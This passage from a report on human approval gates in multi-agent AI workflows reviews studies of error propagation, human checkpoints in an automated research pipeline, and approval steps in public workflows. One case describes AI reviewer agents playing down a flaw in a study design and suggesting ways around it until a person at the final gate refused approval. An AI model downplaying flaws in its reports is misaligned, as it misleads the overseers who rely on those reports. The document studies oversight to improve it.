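Singh and Pawar advise placing a gate at the first handoff, then the second, and omitting the third if resources are short. Their results strongly support the first gate but are less informative about the second, where a different kind of check might find errors that the number-matching program missed. Their more general advice is to check work just before a step that makes it harder to verify, such as merging several agents' results or saving a fact to an agent's long-term memory. That seems sensible, although the experiment tested only a single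 line of agents.

### How far an error travels

Agents don't always work in a line. They may vote, debate or send drafts back for revision, and an agent may weaken an error as well as pass it on. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model these possibilities by measuring each agent separately. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error, and an AI judge scores how much each agent's input and output change. For each agent they then estimate

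change in output = *M* · *A* · (changes in what the agent receives)

*A* describes how incoming messages combine into the agent's input, and *M* describes how the agent responds to that input. Both are matrices because the model tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can lead to another.

With one kind of error and three agents in a line, the change in the final output is the original error multiplied by each agent's response. If the responses are 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2, the final output changes by 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.54 times the original error. The middle agent halves the error and the last one increases it by 20%. If an error reaches the final agent by several routes, the contributions from each route add up.

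Yu and colleagues tested the model on six arrangements of agents with three Qwen language models. Its predictions of which arrangements errors would affect most had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured results, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a formula that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. The model was barely better than the formula at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It is therefore more useful for finding fragile workflows than for estimating how much damage an error will do.

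The experiments also show that an error does more harm when all the agents receive it than when only one does. When the input shared by all the agents contained a factual error, accuracy averaged across the six arrangements fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the language model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all its agents received one.

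An agent that receives a clean copy of the facts can contradict one that doesn't. In the financial chain, no later agent had a clean copy, so one agent's mistake spread to all of them. This suggests that a person with time for only one check should review the instructions and facts that all the agents will use.

### The same reviewer, early and late

Suppose a company produces 1,000 reports, each based on one figure, and an AI agent gets 10% of the figures wrong. The next table uses invented numbers to show the effect of one reviewer in three positions. An early review happens before other agents use the figure, and a late review happens after they have finished the report.

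| Per 1,000 reports (illustrative) | Early, with the source | Late, with only the text | Late, with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| False override rate | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Wrong figures repaired | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Right figures spoiled | 9 | 27 | 9 |
| Figures right after review | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Reports to rewrite | 0 | 47 | 89 |

A reviewer who sees only the polished text has to rely on what sounds plausible. Her break-even error rate, above which her review does more good than harm, is then 13%, so at an error rate of 10% she does more harm than good. With the source, her break-even rate is about 1.2%. Checking late is then just as accurate as checking early, but every change means rewriting a finished report.

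The early check can't catch errors that other agents make afterwards, and this table leaves those errors out. Suppose the later agents introduce an error into 5% of the reports that were still right. The early check then leaves 92.2% of reports right. The late check with the source leaves 96.2% right, provided the reviewer still catches 80% of all errors, but the company has to rewrite about 125 reports. The best position for the check depends on where the errors arise and how much effort it takes to redo the work, but the reviewer needs the source in any position.

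### Human gates in social science research

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a system of eight agents that turns a dataset into a research paper, with human checkpoints between steps. The agents examine the data, propose a question, plan the analysis, estimate the effect, and draft and review the paper.

The researchers compared two versions of the system. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared. In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code that prepared the data and estimated the effects, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the constrained version, fixed code did this work, and a person had to approve the research question, the identification strategy and the decision to publish. An identification strategy is a plan for separating cause from coincidence, such as comparing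 people affected by a new policy with similar people who weren't.

Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets, for 100 runs per version. Three experts graded the results without being told which version had produced them, and the majority verdict counted.

| Share of runs | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible with the data | 83% | 37% |
| Identification strategy credible | 65% | 31% |
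| Results and text consistent | 78% | 29% |
| Critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The experts also chose a main cause for each failed run. Invented references or facts were the main cause in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 constrained ones. Mismatches between the results and the text fell from 18 to 3, infeasible questions from 17 to 4, and poor identification strategies from 15 to 5. Data-processing errors were the main cause of only one failure in each version.

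The theory behind the experiment predicts that the constraints help most on data unlike the model's training data. Zhu and colleagues could not see that training data, so they used the number of search results in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, as a rough measure of familiarity. The least familiar dataset by far was a Qing dynasty population register from Liaoning, China, covering about 1749 to 1909.

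| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, unconstrained | Failures, constrained | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey (CHNS) | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study (CHARLS) | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 |
| Qing-dynasty register | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 |

The gap was largest for the register, as predicted. But familiarity doesn't explain the order of the other three, because the gap was larger for UK Biobank than for the less familiar CHARLS. With 25 runs per version on each dataset, chance could account for much of these differences. Even the 20-point difference between the gaps for the register and UK Biobank has a standard error of about 15 points. PubMed is also an imperfect guide to what a language model was trained on, since it covers mostly medicine.

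The constraints removed a broadly similar share of failures on every dataset, from 69% on CHARLS to 82% on the register. The gap was therefore largest on the register mainly because it had more failures to remove. Similarly, a reviewer who catches the same share of errors everywhere will prevent more of them where errors are more common, as in the first section's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar cases.

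### How much the people at the gates contributed

The constrained version used fixed code as well as human review, so human review alone does not explain the drop from 72% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They tested all four combinations of gates and fixed code on CHNS and CHARLS, with 20 runs for each combination.

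| Share of runs with a critical failure | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

In the ablation, the human review gates reduced the failure rate by 15 percentage points with fixed code and by 25 points without it. Fixed code made a larger difference, reducing the rate by 25 points with gates and by 35 points without. Overall, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 without, a substantial difference that could still be due to chance. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, since 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without it.

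Gates and fixed code seem to prevent some of the same failures. In an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, removing both did more harm than the two separate removals combined, which means the gates prevented fewer failures when fixed code was already there. The researchers suggest instead that the two may strengthen each other, but they consider the ablation too small to settle the matter.

The scoring also favours the gates. The researchers counted a run as a success at containing the error if the person at the last gate refused to approve a flawed study. So 35% of constrained runs could lack a credible identification strategy while only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 runs lacked one but did not count as failures, presumably because a person had withheld them. Counting them would raise the failure rate for constrained runs to at least 35%, compared with 72%.

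Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for a journal that wants to keep false claims out of print, but not for a researcher who wants a usable study, because a gate that rejected everything would then have no failures. Refusals don't explain all of the constrained version's advantage, since it also produced credible identification strategies about twice as often.

The blinding was probably also incomplete, because the experts could tell which version a record came from if it ended with a person's refusal. The constrained version also had extra AI agents for the approval steps. The study didn't measure how long people spent at the gates or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

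In one run, fixed code and a human gate together stopped a flawed study. The system proposed comparing rural and urban residents to find out whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation. The question passed the first gate. A fixed-code test then showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. The AI reviewers played this down in early drafts and suggested ways around it, and only later treated it as a serious flaw. The person at the last gate, who had the test result as well as the text, refused to approve the study.

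### Approval steps in public workflows

Published designs rarely include a human review step. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform for connecting language models to services such as email and databases. They traced what could happen to each model's output.

| Path from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
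|---|---|---|
| Reaches an outside service after automatic checks or other processing | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Reaches an outside service directly | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside service found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Passes a person before reaching an outside service | 167 | 2.78% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an outside service, 3.9% had a detectable human gate. Automatic checks are often weak substitutes. In one invoice workflow, a program repairs the format of the model's answer, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with earlier records. Ambiguous cases go to a person. But if the model misreads an amount and the result looks normal, these checks may miss the error because they don't compare the amount with the original invoice.

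Workflow files show how someone designed a process, but not how often the model is wrong, whether anyone uses the workflow, or whether reviewers read what they approve. Many public workflows are examples or tutorials, and companies may add approval steps to their private versions. The survey also counted only explicit approval steps. One of its examples saves email replies as drafts, so a person still has to send them even if the file contains no approval step.

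### Irreversible steps

Someone can still catch an error in a draft later, but once an agent has sent the email, paid the invoice or deleted the files, catching the error may not prevent the harm. A check just before such a step is also the last chance to stop errors from all the earlier steps. In the 20-step example above, a third of tasks contain an error that this check could catch.

The first section's condition for worthwhile review, which compares the harm review prevents with the harm and burden it adds, shows how much this matters. Suppose 2% of the payments an agent prepares are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors, wrongly stops 1% of the correct payments at a loss of $20 each, and costs $10 per payment. Each review then costs about $10.20 on average, including the losses from wrongly stopped payments.

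If a wrong payment loses $5,000 for good, the review prevents an average loss of $50 per payment and is clearly worthwhile. With the same reviewer and error rate, it prevents an average loss of only $1 if the bank can reverse a wrong payment for $100. An organisation that can afford only a few checks should therefore usually put them before the steps it can't undo.

It can also make some of those steps reversible. In the earlier example, the agent could move old customer files to a folder for 30 days before deleting them, which gives the manager time to notice that a lawsuit depends on them. This may be better than asking for approval every time, which can cause approval fatigue.

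Tang and colleagues likewise recommend human approval before external actions. They base this on their survey and two example workflows, and did not test whether approval reduces harm. In one example, a person can approve or reject a post before it is published, and if nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. An approval step needs a rule like this for when nobody answers. If the action is irreversible, the safest default is usually to do nothing until someone replies.

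### Repairing the work after a catch

By the time a reviewer finds an error, other agents may already have used it. *FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in agents' work, distinguishes an error's root cause from the steps that carry it forward and from its symptoms. In the Boeing report, the wrong cost figure is the root cause, the growth rate carries it forward, and the sentence about headwinds is a symptom. Deleting the sentence would leave the growth rate in place, and another agent could use it to write a similar one.

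The root cause of an error can be hard to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes 44 failed runs to incorrect verification, but the errors began in five different ways. In 16 runs an agent had made a wrong decision, and in another 16 it had invented something. The rest began with a corrupted handoff, a misread observation or a faulty set of instructions. Tracing an error is easier if each figure has a note of its source and the system records which later results use it.

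The study by Yu and colleagues suggests that repairing one agent can be enough if it is the right one. They disabled selected agents' functions in six workflows, which cut accuracy from 32% to 17%. Each repair method could then restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Restoring the agent that their model identified raised accuracy to 31%. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most worked less well, because a large change may come from an error earlier in the workflow.

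*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) proposes that future tools let a person change a completed step and continue from there without rerunning the whole chain. This would save work if the earlier steps were sound. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds that going back to a nearby checkpoint would have helped in only a minority of failed runs, because most would have repeated the same faulty plan. The person may therefore need to go back to the plan itself.

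Someone also has to confirm that the correction reached the finished work. In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the gates flagged 266 errors, and only one was a false alarm. But in 87 cases, the next agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. Singh and Pawar expect that giving the agent the correct value, instead of a note about the error, would prevent many of these gaps.

### Using a correction again

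A correction repairs one case, but the system may make the same mistake on the next. To prevent this, an organisation can write a rule, such as comparing every cost figure with the company's filing before the analyst agent receives it. A rule takes effect at once, but it covers only the cases its author thought of. The organisation can also turn the case into a test, checking every new version of the system against the Boeing question and its known answer. The test doesn't prevent the error, but it shows whether the error has come back.

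The correction can also become a training example, and the system may then handle similar cases that no rule covers. One example among millions will probably have little effect, though, and retraining can introduce new errors, so the organisation should also test the new version on familiar cases.

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, propose a routine for keeping such lessons. After each review of a change to a program, an AI agent would summarise the problem, the reviewers' main comments and the final decision for other agents to search during later reviews. They have not yet tested the idea, and they leave open how long to keep these records and when to stop using them. Those questions matter because an old correction can become wrong when the code or the law changes.

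Some corrections are themselves wrong. The invented reviewer in the first section makes 53.5 changes per 1,000 familiar cases on average, and 28.5 of them replace a right answer with a wrong one. A system trained on those changes would learn more errors than corrections. On unfamiliar cases, only 18 of her 218 changes are wrong, or about 8%, so those corrections are much safer to reuse. A second person should confirm her corrections to familiar cases before they become rules, tests or training examples.
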